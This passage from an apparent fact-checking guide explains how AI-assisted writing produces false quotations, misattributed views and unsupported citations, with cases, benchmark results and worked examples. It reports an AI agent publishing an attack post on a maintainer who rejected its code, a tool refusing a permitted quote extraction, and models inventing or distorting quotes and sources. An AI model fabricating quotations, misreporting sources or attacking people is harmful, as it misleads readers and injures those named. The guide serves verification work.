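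In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports having later counted 26 quotations that did not hold up. The book has more than 400 citations, but dividing 26 by 400 would not give an error rate, because some citations may not accompany quotations.

#### How the errors got in

Rosenbaum says he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. At least two of these tasks could have introduced errors.

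A language model can produce false quotations even when asked to extract them from a document it has been given. *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* (Lasica, 2026), an interview published on the same day as the book, reports that Rosenbaum often gave ChatGPT a transcript, asked for five good quotes and got some that were not in it. He therefore already knew about this problem when the book came out.

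The other is editing. Rosenbaum says that AI "fixed" some quotations during 15 months of editing. This would explain a quotation like McIntyre's, which has a real opening and an altered ending. It explains Swisher's and Barrett's less well, because an edited quotation should still resemble something the speaker said. Broussard's looks more like a research error that kept the words but lost their source. These are inferences from the finished text, and confirming them would require the drafts.

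#### Why the editors missed them

The book went through five editorial rounds with more than 4,000 tracked changes, and the editors and proofreaders challenged citations. Rosenbaum says AI errors were easy to catch at first, because they were dead links, false DOIs and quotations with no source. Some errors that looked correct got through.

An editor reading for sense has little reason to question a fluent sentence credited to a suitable expert. More rounds of editing don't solve this unless somebody opens the sources, and each round can change a quotation that somebody has already checked. Somebody therefore has to compare the quotations with their sources after the last edit, or the editor has to keep them out of any text given to a model for polishing.

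The newspaper first asked Rosenbaum about a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Outsiders cannot ask an anonymous speaker whether they said the quoted words, so the writer's notes or recording are the only evidence.

### A paraphrase that became a quotation

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular software library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what he identified as an AI agent, a model set up to carry out tasks online. A post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. The story cited Shambaugh's blog, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* found that the story quoted words the blog did not contain, including "the boundary between human intent and machine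 output will grow harder to trace".

One of the story's two authors, Benj Edwards, took full responsibility in a statement, which Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces. He was ill with COVID and working from bed, adding material from Shambaugh's latest post to an existing draft. The sequence was as follows:

1. Edwards asked an AI tool to extract verbatim passages from the post. The tool refused, because the post described harassment.
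2. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and came away with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words.
3. He had the paraphrase in his outline notes as if it were quotation.
4. He put it into the draft without comparing it with the post.

The false quotations were in place by the third step, before anyone else saw the draft. Edwards's co-author trusted him to supply accurate quotes. The site had a written rule against publishing unlabelled AI material, but Edwards could follow it only if he knew he had such material. Comparing the quotes with the post would have caught the error in minutes, because the post was only a couple of pages long.

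Because his blog blocks AI agents, Shambaugh guessed instead, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotes. Edwards's account is better evidence, since he was describing his own actions. It is also more worrying for a checker because, if he is right, the model had the full text, as it did with Rosenbaum's transcripts, and the user still ended up with words that were not in it. A model's list of quotes from a document therefore needs the same comparison with the source as quotes it generates from memory.

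Shambaugh also wrote that Ars Technica had not contacted him, so nobody had taken the fourth step either. The site withdrew the story the same day and later apologised. Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed Edwards by the end of February.

### Speakers who do not exist

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, has been collecting false quotations attributed to its staff. In September 2025 it described some that the news site WinBuzzer had credited to two employees, Corynne McSherry and Eva Galperin. The site linked to the pieces the quotations supposedly came from, but neither woman had written any such piece. The journalist, who was also the site's editor, repeated McSherry's quotation in two more stories, so anyone who searched for it would have found it three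 times. He admitted that the quotations were false and blamed the AI tools he used for research and citations.

Other outlets made up the speaker as well as the quote. In June 2025 the Arabian Post quoted "Linh Nguyen" of EFF on neighbourhood monitoring apps. Nobody at EFF remembers a colleague of that name, and EFF could find no such person working in digital privacy.

A year later, EFF listed five more experts who do not exist. A site called News-USA Today (no relation to USA Today) had quoted all five as EFF staff within two months. EFF tried to reach the site and got no answer. The site then published a story that quoted a "Jared Cohen" as EFF's executive director, and he does not exist either. EFF has not established that AI produced these articles. A person could have invented the names, but the check is the same either way.

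When the speaker is unfamiliar, it is quicker to check the person before the words. A failed search for the words shows only that the checker did not find them, but an employer can usually say at once whether somebody works there. Searching the web for the name alone helps little if the name is common. Many real people are called Emma Rodriguez, one of the five names, and finding one does not show that she worked at EFF. The checker should search for the name and the employer together, on a staff page or in earlier publications, and then write to the organisation in case the person has left.

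### Asking a model for the author

A checker who has a quotation but no author might ask a model who said it. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how well 11 models do this. They built a test called AttriBench from a collection of 500,000 quotations, keeping only those of 5 to 30 words.

The researchers also wanted to know whether accuracy depends on the author's race and gender. A simple comparison between groups could not show this, because models do better with famous authors and the White men in the collection were more famous on average. They measured fame as the base-10 logarithm of the number of Google results for an author's name. White men averaged 5.26 and Black women 4.77, so the men had about three times as many results.

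To remove this difference, a program matched each Black woman with a Black man, a White woman and a White man of similar fame and took the same number of quotations from each. The resulting "intersectional" set has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, and the average fame of the four groups differs by less than 0.002. A second set has 7,656 quotations by Black, White, Asian and Latino authors, matched the same way but without regard to gender.

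The researchers asked the models about each quotation in two ways. In the direct request, they asked who the author was. In the indirect request, they asked for a brief summary of the context in which the author wrote the quotation, without mentioning authorship. Models had to answer in one sentence.

GPT-5.1, one of the best performers, named the right author for 26.7% of the intersectional set when asked directly and for 13.0% when asked only for context. At least six of the 11 models stayed below 10% even with the direct request. Berman and colleagues also give the share of answers with no author for each group. The groups are equal in size, so averaging those shares gives an estimate of how often the models named the wrong person:

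| Model and request | Right author | Wrong author | No author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 26.7% | 60.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13.0% | 29.2% | 57.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, direct | 22.5% | 66.5% | 11.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, indirect | 16.4% | 49.2% | 34.4% |

When GPT-5.1 named someone, it was right about 31% of the time with either request. For Kimi-K2.5, the figure was about 25% both times. The names given in response to the indirect request were no more accurate, which suggests that the models were not mainly leaving out names they were likely to get wrong. A name is therefore no more trustworthy because the model volunteered it. Kimi-K2.5 overtook GPT-5.1 on the indirect request because it named somebody more often, which made it both right and wrong more often.

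#### Gaps by race and gender

Every model was significantly more accurate for White men than for each of the other three groups, with both requests. On the direct request, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for the other groups. Accuracy was lowest for Black women. On the four-race set, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino and Asian authors when asked directly.

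The researchers had matched the authors for fame, so fame is unlikely to explain these gaps. They also checked whether the White men's quotations appear online next to the author's name more often than the other groups' quotations do. In a subset of 3,188 quotations, the average frequency was about the same for all four groups. Neither measure captures everything that may have been in a model's training data, so the cause is still unknown.

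#### Two measures of omitted credit

In one example, GPT-5.1 correctly named Alice Walker when asked who wrote a quotation, but left her out when asked about its context. Berman and colleagues call such omission "suppression" and measure it in two ways. Let q be a quotation, a(q) its true author and M(q) the set of authors whom the model names. The indirect request is x_ind(q), and ∅ means that the set is empty. The first measure is the probability that the answer to an indirect request names nobody:

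S_omit = Pr( M(q) = ∅ | x(q) = x_ind(q) )

For GPT-5.1, the figure was 47.1% with White men and 63.9% with Black women. Across all models, the average gap between these two groups was about 15 percentage points.

A model may leave a name out because it doesn't know it, and then silence is better than a guess. The second measure removes that excuse. The researchers added five quotations with their authors, R(q), to the request, and one of the five was always the quotation in question. They then measured how often the answer still lacked the right name:

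S_evid = Pr( a(q) ∉ M(q) | x(q) = x_ind(q, R(q)); a(q) ∈ R(q) )

This measure counts wrong names as well as missing ones. For GPT-5.1 the rate fell to between 3.6% and 4.6% in all four groups, though the researchers ran it on only 1,200 of the quotations. The gap stayed large for weaker models. Llama-4 Maverick failed to name 15.1% of White men and 25.6% of Black women, even though their names were in the request. Much, but not all, of the first gap therefore seems to come from what the models can recall.

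The researchers argue that models name the author more often for some groups than for others, not that a model must always name the author when nobody has asked. Users can largely avoid the problem by supplying the source and asking for the name. When the request included "mentioning the author if relevant" along with the five quotations, all 11 models gave the right name almost every time.

#### Limits of the test

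The models had to answer from memory, without web search. The researchers also turned off reasoning, the working that many models generate before they answer, except in one model where it could only be set to a minimum. Users who turn on web search and reasoning may get much better results, and newer models may also do better.

AttriBench's answer key comes from a quotation collection, which can contain popular misattributions, so a model can be marked right for repeating one and wrong for naming the true author. The researchers discarded quotations that the collection listed under several authors, and a hand check of 200 others found two (1%) with the wrong author, far too few to explain the low scores. AttriBench tests only real quotations, so it doesn't measure how often models make up quotations.

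### Early tests of AI search tools

In early 2025, the first widely used tools that search the web did badly at finding sources, although being able to search should in principle help. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight of them in February, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the results in March. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results.

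The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok declined to answer less often than the free ones, so they gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones.

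These numbers describe products that their developers have since replaced, and the researchers ran each query only once. Later tests have mostly measured something else. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a Wired test that asked about a news event rather than an excerpt. Some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as the news broke. Rao and Callison-Burch's test of references, in which models with web search got most details right, suggests that search has improved. But those models started from a title and an author, whereas someone tracing a quotation has only the words.

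An exact-phrase Google search takes seconds and leads to a page the checker can read. The checker has to look up a chatbot's answer anyway, so a chatbot is most useful as a source of leads when the phrase search fails.

### Where the check fails

A real remark from a lecture, a radio programme or a private letter may leave no trace online, and automatic transcripts of recordings contain mistakes. A checker who can't find a quotation can therefore conclude only that it was "not found", unless the speaker or a complete record rules it out.

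Speakers can also be wrong about their own words. They may forget what they said years ago or deny remarks they regret, so if a recording contradicts a denial, the recording is better evidence. They may also wrongly assume they said a sentence because it fits their views, which is why the fourth step includes asking them where they said it.

A false quotation can also appear on the website of the person it is attributed to. Shambaugh copied one of the quotations that Ars Technica had invented into his blog to disown it. A search of the blog for "publish them online at scale" now finds those words in quotation marks next to his name, and only the surrounding paragraphs show that he never wrote them.

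## Checking that a real source supports the view assigned to it

Most attributions report in the writer's own words what somebody found, argued or believes, so a search for exact wording can't show whether they are accurate. The checker has to read the source and decide whether it supports the sentence, which takes longer than confirming that a source or a quotation exists.

### The support test

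1. Split the sentence into single claims, each of which could be right while the others are wrong. Small words count. "Proved" is stronger than "suggested", and "workers" covers more people than "64 workers at one port".

2. Find the passage that bears on each claim. Use the full text if possible, because an abstract may leave out a study's limits. Read far enough on either side to see whose view the passage expresses.

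3. Put "according to" and the name of the source in front of the claim. Ask whether a careful reader of the passage would agree with the resulting sentence. The reader may do simple arithmetic but may not add facts from elsewhere.

4. Give each claim a verdict and correct the sentence.

| Verdict | What the checker found | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A passage that contains the claim at full strength | None |
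| Partly supported | A passage that supports a narrower or weaker claim | Cut the claim down to fit the passage |
| Unsupported | No passage that bears the claim out | Find another source or delete the attribution |
| Contradicted | A passage that is incompatible with the claim | Delete the claim or report what the passage contains |

### The origin of the test

The third step comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call their standard "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. It applies when a system generates a sentence s and also supplies a set of passages P. The sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence:

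"According to P, s."

Many sentences make sense only in context. In the researchers' example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". A reader who sees only that answer can't check it, because "he" could be anyone. The researchers therefore replace the sentence s with E(c, s), a paraphrase that keeps the meaning s had in its context c but can stand alone. Here the paraphrase is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The reader then judges whether "According to P, E(c, s)" is true, where P is the source passage. A passage with Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) is enough, even if it doesn't state his age, because the reader can work it out.

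The researchers' raters first judged, without seeing the source, whether they could understand the system's sentence. They then judged whether the source supported all of it. Hiding the source kept them strict, since people who can see it may unconsciously fill the gaps in an unclear sentence. A checker can similarly write down the sentence's claims before opening the source.

AIS has only two outcomes, and a statement fails if its wording is misleading, context is missing or even one detail is slightly changed. The four verdicts above are just as strict but also show what needs correcting.

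### Sentence 3 of the sample passage

The third sentence of the sample is "A 2016 study by Dravik and Osterlane proved that explaining a safety rule every month makes workers follow it." The study exists, so the checker opens it and goes through the claims:

| Claim | What the study contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dravik and Osterlane published a study in 2016 | Their names and that year | Supported |
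| They studied monthly explanations | A comparison of workers who did and did not remember a recent explanation | Unsupported |
| Workers follow a rule after an explanation | 64 workers at one port, some of whom followed it somewhat more often | Partly supported |
| The study proved that the explanation was the cause | A statement that the authors could not tell cause from effect | Contradicted |

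The link found in the study could run the other way, if workers who already follow the rules listen more closely when somebody explains them. A hurried checker might still pass the sentence, because the study is on the right subject and did find a link.

The authors' statement contradicts the claim that they proved a cause, but it does not show that explanations have no effect. A corrected sentence would be: "In a 2016 study of 64 workers at one port, Dravik and Osterlane found that those who remembered a recent explanation of a safety rule followed the rule somewhat more often, but the researchers could not tell which caused the other."

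### Findings that grow in the retelling

Sentence 3 states a finding too broadly, omits its hedges and presents a correlation as a cause. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives examples from real model summaries.

In one case, researchers tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. They concluded that either of two once-weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this purpose. That claim omits the doses, the time limit and the placebo comparison, and it adds a general assurance of safety.

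Another study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". An association alone does not establish that these choices lower the risk, because women with healthier habits may also differ in income or medical care.

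Hedges are easy to lose because they are short. If researchers write that a treatment may shorten recovery, a summary that drops "may" turns a possibility into a definite claim. A summary can also turn a finding into advice. Researchers in one study wrote that their results supported using the Mediterranean diet for certain patients, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

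#### How often summaries overgeneralize

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did at least one of three things:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

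Some originals already contained such conclusions, so the researchers subtracted those. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them had a generalized conclusion, an excess of 45. The table gives this excess per 100 medical abstracts for a plain request and for one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
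|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested that way except Claude. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

The researchers also compared three of the models with experts who had summarized the same 100 medical articles for a journal's news service. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds of such a conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which does not mean that nearly five times as many summaries contained one. If, for example, 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 68% of the models' would have.

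These figures measure broader wording, and some of it is harmless. For example, the study counted DeepSeek's change from "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many generalizations are justified, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported the ones they counted. They also collected their last summaries in March 2025, from models that developers have since replaced. The study is therefore better evidence of what to look for than of how often current models overgeneralize. The quickest things to compare in a source and its summary are the people studied, the verb and its tense.

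### Views assigned to the wrong person

A source can contain a view that its author rejects. For example, Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* gives the standard definition of a fallacy, an argument that seems valid but is not, in order to attack it. A checker who searches the book will find the definition, but it would be wrong to write that Hamblin defined a fallacy this way. A checker can make the same mistake with an objection that a philosopher raises in order to answer it, or with the losing side's argument in a court ruling. Phrases such as "it might seem" and "critics hold" are signs that the author may not hold the view, and the author's reply may be several pages further on.

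A straw man misrepresents an opponent. Suppose somebody defending AI summaries wrote, "Peters and Chin-Yee want to rid science of general statements, but without general statements there would be no science." The second half is reasonable, and the two researchers agree with it, calling generalizations an essential part of science when the evidence warrants them. They object to summaries that go further than the text they summarize, and the defender has not answered that objection.

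A straw man usually leaves out what the opponent conceded. To detect one, the checker should read the passages where the opponent limits the claim or replies to objections, restate the position with those limits, and see whether the refutation still works.

#### Credit that drifts to a famous name

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", but people often credit Charles Darwin. A checker that only looks for the phrase would miss this mistake, because later editions of *On the Origin of Species* contain it. Darwin names Spencer in the same sentence, so the checker has to read the whole sentence. If an author credits an idea to someone else, the checker should follow that reference back until it reaches a person who presents the idea as their own.

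Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, argue that a writer who cites a famous figure and overlooks the original source credits the wrong person and shows a limited understanding of the field. They add that misattribution does most harm to groups whose work already gets too little credit, and that researchers who use model-generated text must make sure it credits ideas to their original authors. Their paper is an argued letter to a journal, not an experiment. Their argument is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that both the invented and the real references in the same papers leaned toward prominent researchers.

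### What a person believes and what is true

To report someone's view, a model has to judge whether the person believes X, regardless of whether X is true. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues used 13,000 questions to test how well 24 models do this. In one task, a user states "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even if X is false.

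GPT-4o correctly acknowledged a user's belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. On the same comparison, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025). Models from May 2024 onward were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one.

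A model that judges whether a view is true, instead of whether the source holds it, can misreport anybody whose view is mistaken or out of date. If asked whether a user's draft defends a discredited theory, it might answer that the theory is wrong, or describe a more defensible theory that the draft does not contain. A reader who knows the subject could easily miss the second error, because the view in the summary is true.

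The results were better for other people's beliefs. With statements such as "Mary believes that X", a false X lowered accuracy by only 1.6% in the newer models, compared with 15.5% in the older ones. The risk therefore seems greatest when users ask about their own notes, drafts or earlier statements. However, the questions were short and involved one person, and longer material is harder. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a retest of how well models track what different people believe and know. On its strictest measure, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. The best model score in 2023 was 12.3.

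In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found that the models they tested can often do the first-person task but answer the wrong question. They gave ten open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) 500 true and 500 false statements, introduced by 18 phrases. After "I vaguely remember that", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. After "I seriously doubt that", accuracy was 14 points lower for true statements than for false ones.

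Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction not to fact-check the statement. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction that required fact-checking lowered it to 37.2%. Someone summarizing a text with a model can therefore try asking what the author claims and telling the model not to judge whether the claims are true. Nguyen and Salim did not test whether this works for long texts, long conversations or the strongest commercial models.

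### Vague attribution

A phrase like "Experts argue that" names no source that a checker could open. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which volunteers wrote to help editors find undisclosed AI text, covers such vague attributions. The blog post *Wikipedia how to spot AI generated writing* quotes the guide's warnings that chatbots may present the views of one or two sources as widely held, or mention several "reviewers" or "scholars" while citing one person. Chatbots may also imply that a list of examples is incomplete when the source gives no sign of any others.

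The editors describe a newer problem with chatbots that can search the web, which may attach a vague statement to a named source, as in "Roger Ebert highlighted the lasting influence", whether or not the source contains anything close. "Lasting influence" is so vague that almost any favourable review could seem to support it, even though naming Ebert makes the sentence look easier to check than "critics highlighted the lasting influence". The checker should ask what Ebert would have had to write for the sentence to be false. If there is no clear answer, the sentence needs a more specific claim before anyone can test it.

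When a vague attribution comes with a citation, the checker can count the people in the cited source who hold the view. There must be at least two to support the word "experts". If there is only one, the checker corrects the claim by naming that person. A claim about "most experts" requires a survey or a review that compares positions in the field, because no number of individual articles can show what the majority thinks. If there is no citation, the claim stays unsupported until the writer supplies one.

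People also write this way, and the guide warns that not all text with these signs comes from AI. A vague attribution is a reason to ask for a name whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### How often cited sources support a model's answer

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested medical answers with a program called SourceCheckup. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), sets out how it works:

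1. GPT-4 writes a question from each of 1,200 web pages. The pages come from a site for patients, a reference work for doctors and a forum where people ask medical questions.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. An answer with three statements and two sources needs six comparisons.

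The researchers then calculate two rates:

statement-level support = statements that at least one source supports / all statements

response-level support = answers in which every statement has support / all answers

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes the 2025 study. For seven models, 50% to 90% of answers contained something the cited sources did not support. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements.

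Similarly, in the earlier version, about 30% of statements from GPT-4 with web search lacked support, but slightly more than half of its answers were fully supported. If each answer had five statements and the failures occurred at random, only 17% (0.7⁵) of answers would have been fully supported. The failures must therefore cluster in some answers, so a checker who finds one unsupported statement has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

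GPT-4 can misjudge whether a source supports a statement, but when three doctors examined 284 pairs of statements and sources, it agreed with their majority 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. The scoring is lenient in that a statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even if the citation beside it is wrong. An unsupported statement may still be true, so the 30% figure does not measure how many statements are false.

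#### A test from 2026

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers more recent models, working as research agents that answer unsolved biomedical questions with citations. Its audit first checks whether each cited work exists and then whether it supports the claim. Two models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged support from the title and abstract. GLM-5.1 was also one of the three models under test. The table gives its verdicts on citations to works that exist:

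| Model | Citations | Supported | Partly supported | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |

"Wrong paper" means the work exists but does not support the claim. Across all three models, the judges GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 put 15.9% and 10.6% of citations in that category, respectively. Both judges ranked GLM-5.1 last, though on few citations. Because the judges did not read the full papers, they may have missed support outside the abstract, and some partial verdicts may be too harsh.

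Partial support is the largest category for the two models that produced most of the citations. Someone checking an AI research report is therefore likely to find many citations to relevant papers that support only part of the citing sentence. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, so good reasoning elsewhere in an answer doesn't show that its citations are correct.

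Errors can enter a report even when the notes behind it are accurate, so the checker has to compare the report's final wording with the source. In a typical deep research system, several agents search and take notes, and an orchestrator agent writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through three such systems. The one with the smallest model hallucinated at every stage, but in the two with stronger models, the main failure was the orchestrator's citation errors.

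Models do better at narrower tasks. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2026 study in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy. Asking a model a specific question about one supplied article may therefore be safer than asking it for a cited report, although the tests of these two tasks are not directly comparable.

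### Real cases with false descriptions

In January 2026, lawyers in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that misdescribed the court decisions it cited. Five days later, the other side replied that the brief contained "fictitious citations, fabricated quotations, and hallucinated legal propositions", according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*

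According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the lawyer who had signed the brief acknowledged the next day that he had revised it with a generative AI tool without verifying the citations. He filed a corrected version and insisted that the cited authorities were real. Brinsa agrees that they were, but the corrected version removed only the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the decisions.

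Removing quotation marks is the right correction for a faithful paraphrase. Here it turned invented quotations into misrepresentations, which are harder to notice because readers can no longer catch them by searching for the exact words. The lawyer needed to open each decision, find the relevant passage and rewrite the sentence to match it.

The lawyer did not recheck the citations, which a junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked before the first filing. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and firm policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. In July the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm because of its safeguards. His clients had already won the fee dispute, so the false descriptions do not seem to have decided the case.

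In an earlier letter to the parties in another case, *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, the same judge noted that some of the authorities in a motion "do not stand for the cited propositions" (Will, 2025).

### Where the test fails

Two checks of the same citation can agree that something is wrong but disagree about what. *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, had two people with legal training label 148 claims as supported, partial, unsupported or miscited, and compared their labels with those of an AI checking tool. The tool flagged 87.5% of the claims that the people questioned, and 80.2% of the claims it flagged were ones they had questioned. But its exact label matched theirs only 45.8% of the time. For most purposes, knowing that a sentence needs work matters more than choosing between "partial" and "unsupported".

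AI checkers also struggle with citations that are nearly right. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that leading models accepted 40% to 63% of citations to legal authorities that dealt with the right topic but made a different point. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,453 citations, many of which researchers had distorted on purpose. The models had the most trouble identifying errors that depend on meaning, such as presenting a finding about Twitter as one about all social media, and less trouble with changed numbers and names.

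The setup of an automated check can greatly change its results. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a program that reads only the start of each cited passage flags several times too many claims as unsupported. A threshold that caught 90% of the easy test errors caught only 37% of harder, human-labelled ones. A vendor's catch rate therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the errors in the test.

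A claim such as "No study has examined this" covers a whole field, so no passage in an ordinary article can support it. The checker should look for a systematic review whose search covered such studies, and note when that search ended.

A source can also support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. A small trial from 20 years ago may fully support a sentence about a drug but be a bad basis for deciding to take the drug. Rashkin and colleagues' standard likewise excludes the quality of the source, so an accurate report of a mistaken article meets it.

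## Checking factual claims about people and concepts

Model outputs often present a scientist's training or the meaning of a technical term as fact without citing a source, so the checker has to find one. Readers often miss errors in these claims because they concentrate on the argument and treat biographical details as background.

### Finding a record for a claim about a person

1. Work out which person the sentence means. Note two or three facts that identify them and do not depend on the claim, such as an employer, a field of work and a book they wrote.

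2. Look for namesakes. Search for the name together with the claim, then see whether the person in the results also fits the identifying facts. For researchers, an ORCID (a personal number that many journals print) separates people with the same name.

3. Find a record that somebody made without using the model's text. The best one usually comes from whoever had to keep it, such as the university for a degree, the awarding body for a prize or the company register for a directorship. Two websites with the same sentence count as one record.

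4. Compare every detail and mark the claim as confirmed, contradicted or not found. If a detail about a living person is "not found", cut it or ask the person.

Claims that link a named person to a crime or to misconduct need a stricter rule. Nobody should use such a claim until a court record, a regulator's decision or careful reporting confirms it. The checker should also find out how the case ended, since prosecutors sometimes drop charges and higher courts sometimes overturn convictions.

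Adding "allegedly" to an accusation that the model invented doesn't help, because the word means that somebody made the allegation. Sending the accusation to others for comment is also unwise, because in many countries a person who repeats a defamatory statement can be liable for it. Asking a question such as "Was this person a party to the case?" avoids repeating the accusation.

### Sentence 4 of the sample passage

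The fourth sentence of the sample is "Brankmoor trained as a lawyer before she turned to sociology." It refers to the Brankmoor who wrote the 2014 book on tidal consent.

The Brankmoor who wrote the 2014 book trained as a nurse, according to her author's note and her university's staff page. A search for "Brankmoor" and "lawyer" finds an O. Brankmoor in a directory of solicitors, and a hurried checker might confuse the two. The solicitor is Oswin Brankmoor, who has written nothing about workplace rules.

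Both probably come from Brankmoor herself, so strictly they are one record. One record is enough for a harmless detail, and her nursing school could settle any doubt. The checker marks the claim "contradicted". The writer can change "lawyer" to "nurse" or cut the sentence, since nothing else in the passage depends on it.

The mistake is plausible because law is a likely background for someone who writes about rules.

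### How a model gets a life wrong

A language model can merge facts about two people with the same name into one biography, because training adjusts the same weights on all the text in which that name occurs. If one Anna Keller is a chemist and another is a pianist, an answer about the chemist may include the pianist's prize. A search for that detail alone would seem to confirm it, because an Anna Keller did win the prize.

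A model can also confuse the roles of people who appear in the same story. In 2023, ChatGPT wrongly identified Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted participant in a bribery scandal. News reports do mention his name alongside the scandal, but he was the whistleblower.

According to p4sc4l's *Large language models demonstrably withhold, soften, or suppress true information*, by late 2024 ChatGPT would not output Hood's name or several others. Claude generated that article, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it lists press reports of the blocks. A checker should not take a refusal to discuss someone as a sign that the person has something to hide or that no information exists.

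When the training text contains little about a person, a model is likely to fill in details that are common in similar biographies. Professors tend to have a doctorate, a research group with an acronym and a few awards, so a model can attribute all three to a professor without any record of them. The risk of false claims is probably highest for people who are slightly known, because a familiar name can trigger an answer even when the model has few facts about the person.

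### OpenAI's PersonQA

PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. OpenAI reported results in April 2025 in its system card (a document describing a developer's tests of a model) for o3 and o4-mini. It published more results in August 2025 with its two open-weight gpt-oss models.

| Model | Report | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April | 47% | 16% |
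| o3 | April | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | April | 36% | 48% |
| o4-mini | August | 36% | 36% |
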